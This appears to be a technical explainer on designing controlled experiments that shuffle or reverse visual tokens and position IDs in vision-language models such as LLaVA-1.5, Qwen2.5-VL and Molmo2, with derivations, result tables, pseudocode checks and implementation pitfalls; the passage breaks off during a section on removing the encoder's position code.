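# Designing controls for experiments on visual token order in vision-language models

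## What a token-order experiment changes in a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph. Most open models join two networks that started out separate. A vision encoder turns the image into a few hundred vectors, and a language model takes those vectors in the same input sequence as the words of the question. The words already have an order, but an image is two-dimensional, so the model's designers have to choose an order for its pieces.

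Token-order experiments test whether the language model uses the order of the image vectors it receives. The experimenter shuffles or reverses the vectors just before they enter the language model and counts how many more questions the model gets wrong. This takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder because vector order is only one of several ways in which an object's location in the picture can affect the answer.

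### From pixels to seats

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a common subject for these experiments. It is old and small by the standards of late 2026, but its pipeline has few components, which makes it easier to change one at a time.

Its vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, arranged in a 24 × 24 grid. It adds a learned vector to each patch that encodes the patch's place in the grid. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) classes these vectors as one-dimensional absolute position embeddings, meaning that each place has its own learned vector and the places are numbered along a line. The position information these vectors add is the *encoder position code*. The patches then go through the encoder's attention layers, where each patch can take in information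 from every other patch, so each output vector describes much more than its own 14 × 14 pixels.

A *projector* converts each vector to the width that the language model expects. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector is a small two-layer network. It handles the vectors one at a time, so it doesn't mix or reorder them. Its output for one patch is a *visual token*, a vector that the language model can process like the vector of a word. The Hugging Face forum thread *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5* describes how the code then inserts the 576 visual tokens into the text sequence where the prompt has an image placeholder.

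They go in row by row from the top left, which is *raster order*. Call a place in the language model's input sequence a *seat*, and count rows, columns and seats from zero. The patch in row $r$ and column $c$ then takes seat

$$s = 24r + c$$

among the visual tokens. Its right-hand neighbour sits one seat further on. The patch directly below it, just as close in the picture, sits 24 seats further on. *C^2ROPE* (2026), a proposal for models that reason about three-dimensional scenes, writes this numbering out as a grid and describes the effect as a loss of spatial locality along the columns.

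The language model that receives the sequence is decoder-only, meaning it generates text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In LLaVA-1.5, the sequence consists of a fixed preamble, the visual tokens, and the question, in that order, and the model appends its answer to the end.

### Three routes from location to answer

Suppose the question is whether a cup stands to the left of a plate. Each token already contains the encoder position code when it leaves the projector, and shuffling the tokens after that point leaves the code intact. If the cup's token retains enough of this code, the language model could recover the cup's location wherever the token appears in the sequence. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* provides some evidence that models rely mainly on this information. It finds that the dominant source of spatial information is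 the vision encoder, whose output encodes the layout of the objects. The language model's middle layers also represent spatial relations on top of the tokens that correspond to objects, but this mechanism plays a secondary role in the predictions.

Position IDs are another route. In attention, each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the former draws on the latter. Nothing in a dot product depends on where the two tokens sit. Position has to come from outside, so the software gives each token a *position ID*, a number from which the language model computes a position encoding. LLaVA-1.5 uses *rotary position encoding*, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the ID, quickly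 for some pairs and slowly for others. Write $R_m$ for the rotation that belongs to ID $m$. A query $q$ with ID $m$ and a key $k$ with ID $n$ then give

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k,$$

so only the difference between the two IDs counts.

In LLaVA-1.5, position IDs number the tokens in sequence order. A patch's ID differs by 1 from that of its right-hand neighbour and by 24 from that of the patch below it. The encoding doesn't mark 24 as special. If the language model uses that difference to mean "one row down", it learned to do so in training.

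The words of the question and the image patches share one sequence of position IDs. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) points out that the relative position of a word and a patch therefore depends largely on whether the text or the image comes first and on the gap between their IDs, regardless of how the word and the patch are related. In LLaVA, the bottom-right patch of an image is 575 IDs nearer to the question than the top-left patch. A shuffle therefore scrambles both the distances among patches and each patch's distance to the question. The distance to the question has no bearing on the layout of objects in the image, but it could still change the model's answer.

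Qwen2-VL and its successors, open models from Alibaba, give each token three position IDs instead of one, for time, height and width. All visual tokens of a still image share the time ID, while the height ID counts rows and the width ID counts columns. Each text token has three equal IDs, which makes the scheme equivalent to ordinary one-dimensional RoPE. One step down in the image is now a difference of 1 in the height ID, so the model doesn't have to learn a row offset of 24. Moving a token also requires deciding whether its height and width IDs move with it, a choice that is easy to miss in LLaVA.

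Two-dimensional numbering is possible in LLaVA too. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) trains variants of the 7B model (7 billion parameters) with four vision encoders, each with and without a rotary encoding of horizontal and vertical patch indices, to isolate the effect of the positional structure. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) removes the position differences within an image by giving every image token the same position embedding. Without any retraining, this raised accuracy on a dataset created for that paper to probe spatial bias. Removing these differences therefore does not necessarily hurt accuracy, and the ordinary numbering can itself lower it.

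The order of the visual tokens would matter even if they all had the same position ID, because of the *causal mask*, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to tokens earlier in the sequence. The first visual token, from the top left of the image, can draw on no other part of the image, while the last, from the bottom right, can draw on all of it. The question comes after the image, so its words can attend to all 576 visual tokens in any arrangement. With equal IDs, the arrangement doesn't affect what those words take from the image in the first layer, because each word takes a weighted sum over the visual tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But in that same layer, each visual token takes in information from the tokens before it but none after it, so from the second layer on, the question draws on vectors whose content depends on the arrangement.

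*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes on both of these effects. Changing the rotary encoding locally in LLaVA reduced the paper's measure of order sensitivity at one point in the network from 2.95 × 10⁻³ to nearly zero (9.5 × 10⁻⁸). For the language model as a whole, the researchers also changed the mask, so that attention between tokens was allowed according to their assigned positions rather than their order in the sequence. They concluded that position and visibility are coupled and that a design has to treat them together.

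The usual shuffle is an *order-and-ID change*, which moves tokens to new places in the sequence and gives them the position IDs of those places. Suppose the token for row 3, column 5 moves from place 77 to place 500. It now has the position ID that the token for row 20, column 20 would normally have, and the mask lets it attend to 500 other visual tokens instead of 77. But its encoder position code is still that of row 3, column 5. The shuffle therefore leaves nearly every token with two conflicting locations, rather than none, and this conflict never occurred in training.

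### The permutation test on LLaVA-1.5

In 2025, Qi and colleagues ran the basic version of the experiment on LLaVA-1.5 7B. They randomly permuted the visual tokens before passing them to the language model and compared accuracy on four benchmarks with and without the permutation.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Raster order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Everyday photographs, open questions | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
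| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture, yes or no | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.20 |
| GQA | Attributes of objects and relations between them | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D | Counting and relative position | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

Qi and colleagues read these numbers as a sign that the language model treats an image as a "bag of tokens", a collection whose order hardly matters. Visual tokens have much larger norms (longer vectors) than word tokens, and Qi and colleagues argue that this makes order matter less by suppressing the effect of the position encoding.

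Of the four rows, POPE supports that reading least, since its questions are about whether an object is present, never where it is. Luzhe Sun, Matthew Walter, Jiawei Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowers a model's score on this benchmark only very slightly. If removing tokens has so little effect, a loss of 0.2 points from rearranging them provides almost no information about the effect of order.

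CV-Bench 2D looks like better evidence because many of its questions depend on position. But the model scores 56.59 percent before the shuffle, and if it answers few of the spatial questions by locating objects, the shuffle can disrupt only those few answers. Many answers could also have changed despite a net difference of a third of a point, if the shuffle made about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. GQA, where relations between objects are common, shows the largest loss, roughly one in every 22 previously correct answers. The bag-of-tokens reading depends on judging that loss to be "hardly any", and the table alone does not justify that judgement.

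A later version of the same work adds a synthetic benchmark, 2DS. Its questions identify objects by colour, shape or both, and concern either absolute or relative position. With tokens in raster order, LLaVA-1.5 scored 70.8 to 79.6 percent on absolute-position questions and 34.4 to 39.4 percent on relative-position questions, for 56.63 percent overall. The same shuffle sharply lowers accuracy on this benchmark.

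That result greatly weakens "bag of tokens" as a description of the model, because the network and the intervention are the same as before and only the questions have changed. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that most VQAv2 and POPE questions can be answered without the order of the tokens. The contrast between benchmarks also counts against two other accounts. If shuffling simply broke the model, VQAv2 would not have held at 77.35. And if the encoder position code were enough for every spatial question, with the seats and IDs contributing nothing, 2DS should have held up too.

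It is still possible that the language model normally gets location from the encoder position code, and makes errors on the shuffled images only because the new IDs contradict that code. The contradiction would then explain the sharp drop, and the drop would be weak evidence of what the model relies on when its input is unaltered.

### Rival explanations and the controls that answer them

The LLaVA-1.5 case shows most of the ways in which a performance drop reported without controls can mislead. The table lists each one with the relevant control. It omits "the language model makes no use of order" and "the language model uses order" because these are the conclusions an experimenter may draw after ruling out the alternatives.

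| Result | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Small drop | The shuffle never reached the language model, or a later step undid it | Inspect the tokens at the language model's input |
| Small drop | Each token carries its location from the encoder | Shuffle before the encoder as well as after the projector, and compare |
| Small drop | The tokens kept their old position IDs | Change order and IDs separately |
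| Small drop | The questions need little of the image | Measure the *floor*, the score with the image content removed |
| Small drop | The questions need the image but not its fine layout | Grade the perturbation from local to global, and include tasks that depend on location |
| Small drop | New errors and new correct answers cancel out | Report the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose answer changes |
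| Small drop | The test is too small to detect an effect | Set in advance how small a loss counts as none, and report the uncertainty |
| Large drop | The input is unlike anything in training (*distribution shift*) | Score each answer against both the original arrangement and the new one |
| Large drop | One unlucky permutation did the damage | Repeat with several random permutations |
| Large drop | One task accounts for the whole loss | Report every task by itself |

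The controls depend on one another, which largely determines the order in which to build them. The first step is to choose where to shuffle the tokens and verify that the shuffle took effect, because a bug that restores raster order makes any model appear to ignore order. The next is to decide whether position IDs move with the tokens, since "shuffled" is ambiguous until then. Experimenters also need to measure the floor before calling a loss small, because losing two points out of a possible three is very different from losing two out of forty. Perturbations of increasing reach can then show how much disorder the model tolerates, with the floor and raster-order performance as reference points.

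An experimenter first needs to find questions on which shuffling the tokens has a measurable effect. Those questions can then be used to test whether a drop in performance comes from lost order or from unfamiliar input. The experimenter has to fix the number of permutations and the choice of tasks before the first run, because choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to get the hoped-for result.

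## Where to shuffle, and how to check that the shuffle worked

Papers use "shuffling" to mean reordering an image at any of three stages: as patches of pixels before the vision encoder, as visual tokens after the projector, or as hidden states inside the language model (the vectors that tokens become after some number of layers). Only a shuffle after the projector changes the tokens' order without changing their contents, so it should be the main condition in a token-order experiment. Shuffles at the other stages are useful comparisons if the experimenter tracks what else they change.

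### Shuffling patches before the encoder

If the experimenter rearranges the image patches before running the whole model, a patch that shows part of a cup gets the encoder position code of its new cell, and its token gets that cell's place in the sequence and position ID. These all agree, which avoids the conflict between locations that a later shuffle creates. But the patch also exchanges information with new neighbours in the encoder, so its token differs from the original, and the model may no longer recognise the cup.

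A drop in accuracy can therefore come from lost recognition as well as lost layout, and it doesn't show which network relied on the layout. Cutting the image can also do damage if the cell edges don't line up with the model's patches. On LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel images, an 8 × 8 grid gives 42-pixel cells, exactly three patches wide, but a 14 × 14 grid gives 24-pixel cells, so cell edges cut through patches.

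The same problem can arise when the pixels are left unchanged. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored only the encoder's position code, so that each patch got the column number of its mirror image. In three models, 84.3 to 93.2 percent of answers to left–right questions then matched the answers for an image that was actually flipped, though some of these answers changed only because the edit disrupted the model. The same edit lowered two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 15.6 and 18.3 points, while actually flipping the image left it unchanged. Counting doesn't depend on which side is left, so the edit must also have damaged the tokens' contents.

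### Shuffling tokens after the projector

Shuffling after the projector changes the order of the visual tokens but leaves each vector bit-for-bit identical, because the encoder has already run. It also disturbs the agreement between a token's new position and the location information already in the token.

How a token comes to carry its location depends on the encoder. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) considers an image of one uniform colour. Encoders that add a learned vector for each position, such as Gemma 3's, turn its identical patches into different tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses rotary encoding, which changes how strongly patches attend to each other but not the values they exchange. Identical patches therefore stay identical, and the language model receives copies of a single vector. In such an encoder, a token can carry its location only through what it gathered from patches that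 differ from one another.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, shuffled both image patches before the encoder and visual tokens after it. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about charts and figures, shuffling tokens lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score from 61.8 to 53.5 percent, and shuffling patches lowered it too. Shuffling tokens lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score from 32.0 to 21.7 percent, but Lee and colleagues report only minimal losses from shuffling patches. This is surprising, since one would expect shuffling patches to do more harm. The difference may arise partly because the patch shuffles were coarser, with grid sizes from 2 to 14. LLaVA-NeXT also divides images into tiles and marks the ends of rows, a structure that shuffling tokens can break but shuffling patches leaves intact.

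### Why video frames are a special case

The closest comparison of the two stages comes from video. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) shuffled the frames of short clips either before or after Qwen3-VL's encoder, using the same permutation, and asked questions from TempCompass, a benchmark about changes over time. To shuffle after the encoder, Rahman recorded the encoder's output on the original clip, permuted it, and passed it to a second run that skipped the encoder.

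| Condition | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Frames shuffled before the encoder | 0.553 | 0.561 |
| Frames shuffled after the encoder | 0.561 | 0.567 |

The choice of where to shuffle changed the results by 0.8 points or less, and in a larger rerun of the 4B model the difference was 0.3 points in the opposite direction. The two shuffles are therefore practically interchangeable for frames.

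Qwen3-VL's encoder takes in video frames two at a time, and patches attend only to patches in the same pair. The encoder's position code marks rows and columns but not time. Moving a frame within the clip therefore changes only which frame it is paired with, so its tokens stay nearly the same. Within a single image, each patch attends to every other patch and gets a code for its own cell. Moving a patch before the encoder changes both its attention and its code, so its token may change too.

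### Shuffling hidden states inside the language model

A shuffle between two layers of the language model happens after the visual tokens have attended to those in earlier positions and the question tokens have attended to the image.

Rahman measured how much this matters by shuffling the frames and then replacing the visual hidden states with those from an unshuffled run. In PerceptionLM 3B, shuffling lowered accuracy from 0.674 to 0.527. Replacing the states at the input to the first layer restored accuracy to 0.674, but replacing them only from layer 14 onwards, halfway through the network, gave 0.531. By then the shuffled frames had already affected hidden states that weren't replaced, such as those of the question.

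A shuffle at a single late layer, such as layer 14, that doesn't hurt performance is no evidence that the model ignores order, because the model may have relied heavily on raster order in earlier layers. Shuffling at successive layers can show where order stops mattering.

### Implementation faults

Qwen3-VL has a second path from the encoder to the language model, called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate encoder layers and adds them to the hidden states at the visual token positions in language-model layers 0, 1 and 2. If an experimenter permutes only the tokens, the language model still receives these features in raster order, and each position combines one patch's token with another patch's features.

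Rahman ran into this problem when restoring the unshuffled hidden states at the input to layer 0. The repair returned Molmo2 and PerceptionLM exactly to their baselines, but left Qwen3-VL 1.6 points (4B) and 1.5 points (8B) below its own on TempCompass, because DeepStack was adding features of the shuffled frames after the repair. On questions about direction of movement from another benchmark, TVBench, the shortfalls were 12.1 points (4B) and 9.9 points (8B). Restoring the hidden states at layers 0 to 2 closed the gap on both benchmarks to within noise.

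In another run, Rahman kept the frames shuffled but put the DeepStack features back in their original order, which is closer to the mistake that a token-order experiment would make. Accuracy rose from 0.558 to 0.572 in the 4B model and from 0.561 to 0.587 in the 8B model, recovering roughly a tenth of the accuracy lost to the shuffle. Rahman treats differences below about 2.5 points as noise, so the size of this leak is uncertain on TempCompass, and the TVBench result suggests that it depends heavily on the task. Cui and colleagues avoided this mistake by moving the DeepStack features along with their tokens.

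Editing tokens can also remove the DeepStack features. A common method, which *Seeing without Looking* uses to drop tokens, is to pass finished vectors to the language model through an input called `inputs_embeds`. If a call contains vectors but no pixels, the encoder doesn't run, and the experimenter has to supply the DeepStack features separately. In Rahman's tests, switching DeepStack off lowered the TempCompass score by about one point with the frames in order, but lowered the score on the movement questions by 14 points (4B) and 6 points (8B).

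**Separators and special tokens.** LLaVA-NeXT puts a learned vector at the end of each row of its high-resolution grid, and Pixtral, an open model from Mistral, uses a row-break token. Many models also mark where an image begins and ends. Shuffling these markers with the patches removes the model's row markings as well as the patch order. The simplest rule is to leave the markers in place and permute only the patches, which requires an explicit list of patch positions.

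**Tiles and thumbnails.** By default, InternVL3 splits an image into up to 12 tiles of 256 tokens each and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. Shuffling the tiles but not the thumbnail leaves the model a small, intact copy of the image. Cui and colleagues used a single tile for their main runs and repeated the test with the default tiling. Experimenters who use multiple tiles should report whether they moved tokens within or across tiles and what they did with the thumbnail.

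**Merged patches.** The Qwen models merge each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token. To simplify this, their software stores the four patches of a block next to each other, so the encoder's patch list isn't in raster order, and reversing rows in that list won't reverse the rows of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL the merger's output may also be out of order, because the encoder groups tokens into attention windows and the Hugging Face code restores their order only after merging. Permuting the tokens after that final sort avoids both problems. For a pixel shuffle, the sides of each cell should be a multiple of 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 in Qwen3-VL, so that no cell edge cuts through a token.

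**Recomputed position IDs.** If the caller doesn't pass position IDs, the `transformers` library computes them. For Qwen models, it needs the original text tokens to locate the image, and if it receives only embeddings, it can fall back on one-dimensional numbering. An experiment meant to change only the token order would then also change the numbering scheme. Cui and colleagues wrote their ID edits for version 4.57.6 and warn that later versions moved some of this code. It is safest to record the IDs from an ordinary run, pass them explicitly and pin the library version.

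### A procedure with its checks

The pseudocode below performs the usual order-and-ID change. Logits are the model's scores for each possible next token.

```
# perm[s] = the token that moves into visual seat s
# extra   = encoder features added in later layers (empty in most models)

record from an ordinary run:
    logits0, inputs, tokens, extra, seats, ids

function run(perm):
    x = copy of inputs
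    x[seats] = tokens[perm]
    e = [f[perm] for f in extra]
    return logits of language_model(x, e, position_ids = ids)

p = a random permutation

check 1: run(identity) gives logits0
check 2: run(p) gives logits0 if a separate piece of code puts
         tokens and extra features back just before layer 0
check 3: tokens[p] and tokens hold the same vectors, each equally often
check 4: text vectors and text position IDs match the ordinary run
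check 5: wherever a layer adds extra features,
         seat s receives the features of token p[s]
check 6: run(p) gives logits that differ from logits0
```

Check 1 has a precedent in the Token Replacement Test from *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026), designed for models that generate intermediate "thought" vectors before answering. Before replacing those vectors, the test takes them out and puts the same ones back to verify that the interception works. *Ablate-to-Validate* reports the result in the first row of each table of replacements. The experimenter should likewise use the identity run as the raster-order baseline, so that any side effect of the editing code is present in both conditions and cancels out of the comparison.

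Comparing logits is better than comparing accuracy, since two runs can reach the same accuracy with different answers. Rounding can also change an answer when two options are tied. In Cui and colleagues' main tests, which used the 16-bit number format bf16, 6.1 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results on CV-Bench had two options with exactly equal scores. Running the check in 32-bit precision on a few dozen questions makes a real fault easier to distinguish from rounding.

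Check 2 catches a mix-up between two ways of reading a permutation. "Token *i* moves to seat *p*[*i*]" and "seat *i* receives token *p*[*i*]" describe inverse permutations, and the identity run can't reveal which one the code uses. The inverse has to run in a different place from the shuffle, because undoing a permutation in the same line of code always succeeds. Check 3 finds lost or duplicated tokens, and check 4 finds a shuffle that has also moved tokens in the question.

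If you forget to permute the DeepStack features, the first four checks still pass. The features stay in raster order, which is correct for the identity run and also correct once check 2 has put the tokens back in that order. Check 5 is meant to catch this mistake, and it has to inspect the features inside the layers that add them.

Check 6 guards against a shuffle that never reaches the language model. In *TIVS* (2026), three random permutations of the image features changed TinyLLaVA's accuracy by only 0.17 points on average over 192 POPE questions. An edit that did nothing would give almost the same figure, but it could not have changed 4.69 percent of the answers, as the permutations did. The check needs an image with some detail, because Qwen2.5-VL's tokens are all alike on a uniform image and even a correct shuffle changes nothing.

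Edits to position IDs need a similar test. Rahman trained a simple classifier to predict a frame's place in the sequence from the first-layer activation of the frame's opening token. The classifier was right 98.8 percent of the time on ordinary runs and 1.1 percent on runs with shuffled IDs, so the new IDs had reached the model.

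## What to do with the position IDs

"Position IDs held fixed" can describe two different experiments. In the usual shuffle, the IDs stay fixed to the slots in the sequence, so a token that moves to a new slot gets a new ID. In an order-only change, each token keeps its ID when it moves. The choice can decide the result. When Rahman shuffled video frames for Molmo2-4B, accuracy fell from 0.728 to 0.545 with the IDs fixed to the slots, but only to 0.715 when the frames kept their IDs.

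### Three changes to four tokens

Suppose an image has four patches, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. Raster order puts them in slots 0 to 3 of the sequence with IDs 0 to 3, and a question word Q follows with ID 4. An experiment can reverse the four tokens, their IDs, or both.

| Condition | Tokens in seats 0–3 | IDs in seats 0–3 | ID of A | A can attend to | ID gap from A to Q |
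|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | A B C D | 0 1 2 3 | 0 | A | 4 |
| Order-and-ID | D C B A | 0 1 2 3 | 3 | D, C, B, A | 1 |
| Order-only | D C B A | 3 2 1 0 | 0 | D, C, B, A | 4 |
| ID-only | A B C D | 3 2 1 0 | 3 | A | 1 |

An order-only change alters which tokens a token can attend to, an ID-only change alters its position ID, and the usual shuffle alters both. The four rows cover every combination, so running the same permutation all four ways shows how much of a loss comes from the IDs, how much comes from the mask, and whether those two effects sum to the total.

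In the notation of the earlier pseudocode, the conditions differ only in what goes into the visual seats:

```
# v   = ids[seats], the IDs of the visual seats
# inv = the inverse of perm

order-and-ID:   tokens[perm]   with IDs  v
order-only:     tokens[perm]   with IDs  v[perm]
ID-only:        tokens         with IDs  v[inv]
```

The inverse in the last line is easy to get wrong. The usual shuffle moves token `perm[s]` to sequence position `s`, where it gets the ID `v[s]`. Giving that token the same ID without moving it requires the inverse permutation. A reversal or a mirror is its own inverse, so using `v[perm]` by mistake has no effect there. With a random permutation, `v[perm]` assigns the IDs differently, and the four runs can no longer be compared as a set. In the Qwen models, each entry of `v` holds three numbers, which have to move together.

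### What the attention formula predicts

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, write attention with the position encoding and the causal mask as separate terms. The same can be done for a single pair of tokens. Let token $i$ have ID $n_i$ and seat $s_i$. Its score for token $j$ is

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{n_j-n_i}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M(s_i, s_j),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector and $M$ is the mask. The layer turns these scores into weights that sum to one and adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_j$ with those weights:

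$$o_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_{ik}}}\, v_j .$$

The IDs appear only in the first term of the score, and the seats only in the second. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two common masks. Under full attention, which vision encoders use, $M$ is zero for every pair. Under the causal mask of a language model, $M$ is zero if $s_j \le s_i$ and $-\infty$ otherwise, which gives later tokens a weight of zero.

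An order-only change moves the visual tokens to different seats but leaves every query, key, value and ID as it was. If the visual tokens have full attention among themselves, $M$ is zero before and after the change, so every score stays the same and each sum has the same terms in a different order. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so each token leaves the layer with the same vector in a different seat, and the argument repeats in the next layer. This property, called *equivariance*, means that permuting the input permutes the output and does nothing else. The question comes after the whole image, so the answer can't change except through rounding.

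For such a model, the architecture guarantees that an order-only shuffle has no effect, so observing no effect only confirms that the code works. For the same reason, the usual shuffle and the matching ID-only change must give the same answers.

Under a causal mask, an order-only change works like a reordering with equal IDs. It changes which visual tokens can attend to which others, and this is the only way it affects the text. What the question words take from the image therefore stays the same in the first layer and changes only from the second layer on. In the example, A used to attend only to itself and now attends to all four tokens, while D used to attend to all four and now attends only to itself.

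You can check an order-only run in a causal model directly by comparing its hidden states after the first layer with those from the ordinary run. The question tokens' states must match, while most of the image tokens' states must differ. If the question tokens' states differ, the position IDs probably kept their original places in the sequence instead of moving with the image tokens.

A stricter check is to let visual tokens attend to later visual tokens as well as earlier ones. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, define a mask that does this while still blocking attention to later text, and apply it at inference to models trained with the causal mask. The models' score for describing relations between images rose from 16.6 to 18.1, so changing the mask does not necessarily break a model. With this mask, an order-only change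 must leave the logits unchanged in a LLaVA model too.

Separating token order from position IDs also matters for claims about the causal mask. Zhu and colleagues placed a target picture in each cell of a 3 × 3 collage and asked whether any picture matched a caption. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy ranged from 65.87 to 77.75 percent depending on the cell. They attribute the differences to the causal mask, partly because accuracy didn't follow the distance between the picture and the text. But moving a picture to another cell also changes its encoder position code and position IDs. Changing only the token order would keep these fixed and so test the mask alone.

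### Shuffled video frames

Rahman ran all four conditions on TempCompass, with whole frames as the units. Molmo2 has full attention among visual tokens, and Qwen3-VL uses causal attention throughout. The shuffled rows are averages over three random seeds.

| Condition | Molmo2-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.728 | 0.710 |
| Order-and-ID | 0.545 | 0.566 |
| Order-only | 0.715 | 0.611 |
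| ID-only | 0.553 | 0.671 |

A separate single-seed run gave Molmo2-4B 0.727 in the order-only condition, against 0.728 for the intact clips, and Qwen3-VL-4B only 0.612 against 0.703.

Molmo2-4B's results nearly match the derivation. Moving the frames with their IDs barely lowers its score, and scrambling the IDs of unmoved frames lowers it about as much as the full shuffle does. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the order-only change lowers the score by 9.9 points and the ID-only change by 3.9. These drops sum to 13.8 points, close to the 14.4 lost in the usual shuffle, so the two effects are roughly additive. The larger effect comes from changing what each frame's tokens could attend to.

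Still, the derivation predicts exact equality for Molmo2, but the scores were 0.715 and 0.728. The most likely reason is the text between the frames. Each frame follows a written timestamp, and Rahman moved the frames but not the timestamps. Reversing the timestamps while leaving the frames and IDs unchanged lowered Molmo2-4B to 0.717, nearly the same loss. Molmo2 O-7B recovered only to 0.654, compared with its original 0.718, and it also lost the most of the three Molmo2 models when Rahman removed the timestamps. In Qwen3-VL-4B the timestamps don't explain the gap, since moving them along with the frames and IDs gave 0.605, no better than before. If the visual span contains separators or text, an order-only shuffle no longer isolates the effect of order, even under full attention.

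In Qwen3-VL, all three of a video token's position IDs (time, height and width) include the frame's place in time. The shuffled score was 0.558. Returning only the time ID to its frame raised it to 0.570, returning only height and width raised it to 0.594, and returning all three raised it to 0.611. A condition that moves only the time ID is therefore mostly the usual shuffle, even if it is labeled "order-only".

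Shi and colleagues had earlier separated the effects of frame order and position IDs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reversing each and measuring the probability of the correct answer. Reversing the time IDs lowered that probability by 1.13 to 1.76 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Reversing the frames while each kept its own ID lowered it by up to 15.45 points. They concluded that temporal information comes mainly from causal attention. That can't hold for every video model, because reversing the frames with their IDs preserved left Molmo2-4B at 0.722.

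Shi and colleagues also shuffled the video IDs in the first layer only, which had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than the reversal across all layers, because rotary encoding applies the IDs in every layer and the later layers still had the correct IDs.

### Left, right, up and down in a single image

For still images, Cui and colleagues separate token order from position IDs in the most detail. They used 650 two-option questions from CV-Bench, 383 on left and right and 267 on above and below, and counted how many answers changed. Their main edit was to mirror the image tokens. In the order-only width mirror, the tokens of each row enter the language model from right to left, but each token keeps its own IDs. A model that infers left and right from token order should then swap its answers.

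| Change | Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-only, width mirror | Left–right | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Order-only, height mirror | Left–right | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Order-only, column by column | Left–right | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| ID-only, width mirror | Left–right | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Order-and-ID, width mirror | Left–right | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Order-only, height mirror | Up–down | 16.9% | 18.7% |
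| Order-only, column by column | Up–down | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| ID-only, height mirror | Up–down | 5.2% | 11.6% |

The width mirror changed no more left–right answers than the height mirror, which should not affect them, or than feeding in the image column by column. Any rearrangement changes a few answers, and these results give no evidence that token order is used to tell left from right. Results were similar for Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, where the order-only width mirror changed 0.3 and 2.0 percent, respectively, of the left–right answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image.

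The up–down figures alone do not establish that the model uses row order to determine what is above what, because row permutations that are not mirrors also change answers. Cui and colleagues tested two such permutations. Among questions answered correctly on both the original and the vertically flipped image, the height mirror changed 23.9 percent of answers in the 3B model and 20.8 percent in the 7B model. Shifting the rows cyclically by half the image changed 15.9 and 11.6 percent, and shuffling the rows at random changed 12.5 and 11.2 percent.

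The mirror has the highest rate, but its lead over both controls isn't clear in either model. In the 3B model, only about half of the answers that changed under the mirror also changed when the image itself was flipped. Up–down answers are therefore sensitive to row order, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model relies on row order to tell up from down.

### How far an ID change turns the vectors

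The tiny ID-only effects on left and right in Qwen2.5-VL are weak evidence, for a reason that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Qwen2.5-VL assigns the width ID to the coordinate pairs with the lowest rotary frequencies, which turn by at most 1.78 × 10⁻⁴ radians per step. In an image 36 tokens wide, a mirror moves a width ID by at most 35 steps, so no angle changes by more than

$$35 \times 1.78\times10^{-4} \approx 0.0062 \text{ radians},$$

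or about a third of a degree. The edited IDs leave the attention scores almost as they were, and almost any model would keep its answers.

InternVL3-2B gives a better test because its one-dimensional IDs act on all frequencies. Mirroring the IDs within each row moves them by up to 15 steps and changes the angles by 0.32 radians on average, more than 50 times the maximum in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet among the left–right questions that the model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, only 2.5 percent of the answers changed. The model was trained with variable spacing between visual IDs, which may have made it less sensitive to them, so this result can't be assumed to hold for LLaVA.

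Anyone who runs an ID-only change should compute these angles first and report their average and maximum. The calculation needs only the old and new IDs and the model's list of frequencies. If the angles barely move, the run can't show whether the model ignores the IDs or depends on them.

### Removing the encoder position code

All these tests left the encoder position code intact. Because each token already carried its location, a language model could be capable of using token order without this affecting the results. To test for such a fallback, Cui and colleagues first removed the horizontal part of that code. In Qwen2.5-VL they gave every patch the same width ID inside the encoder, and in InternVL3-2B they averaged the learned position vectors across the width.

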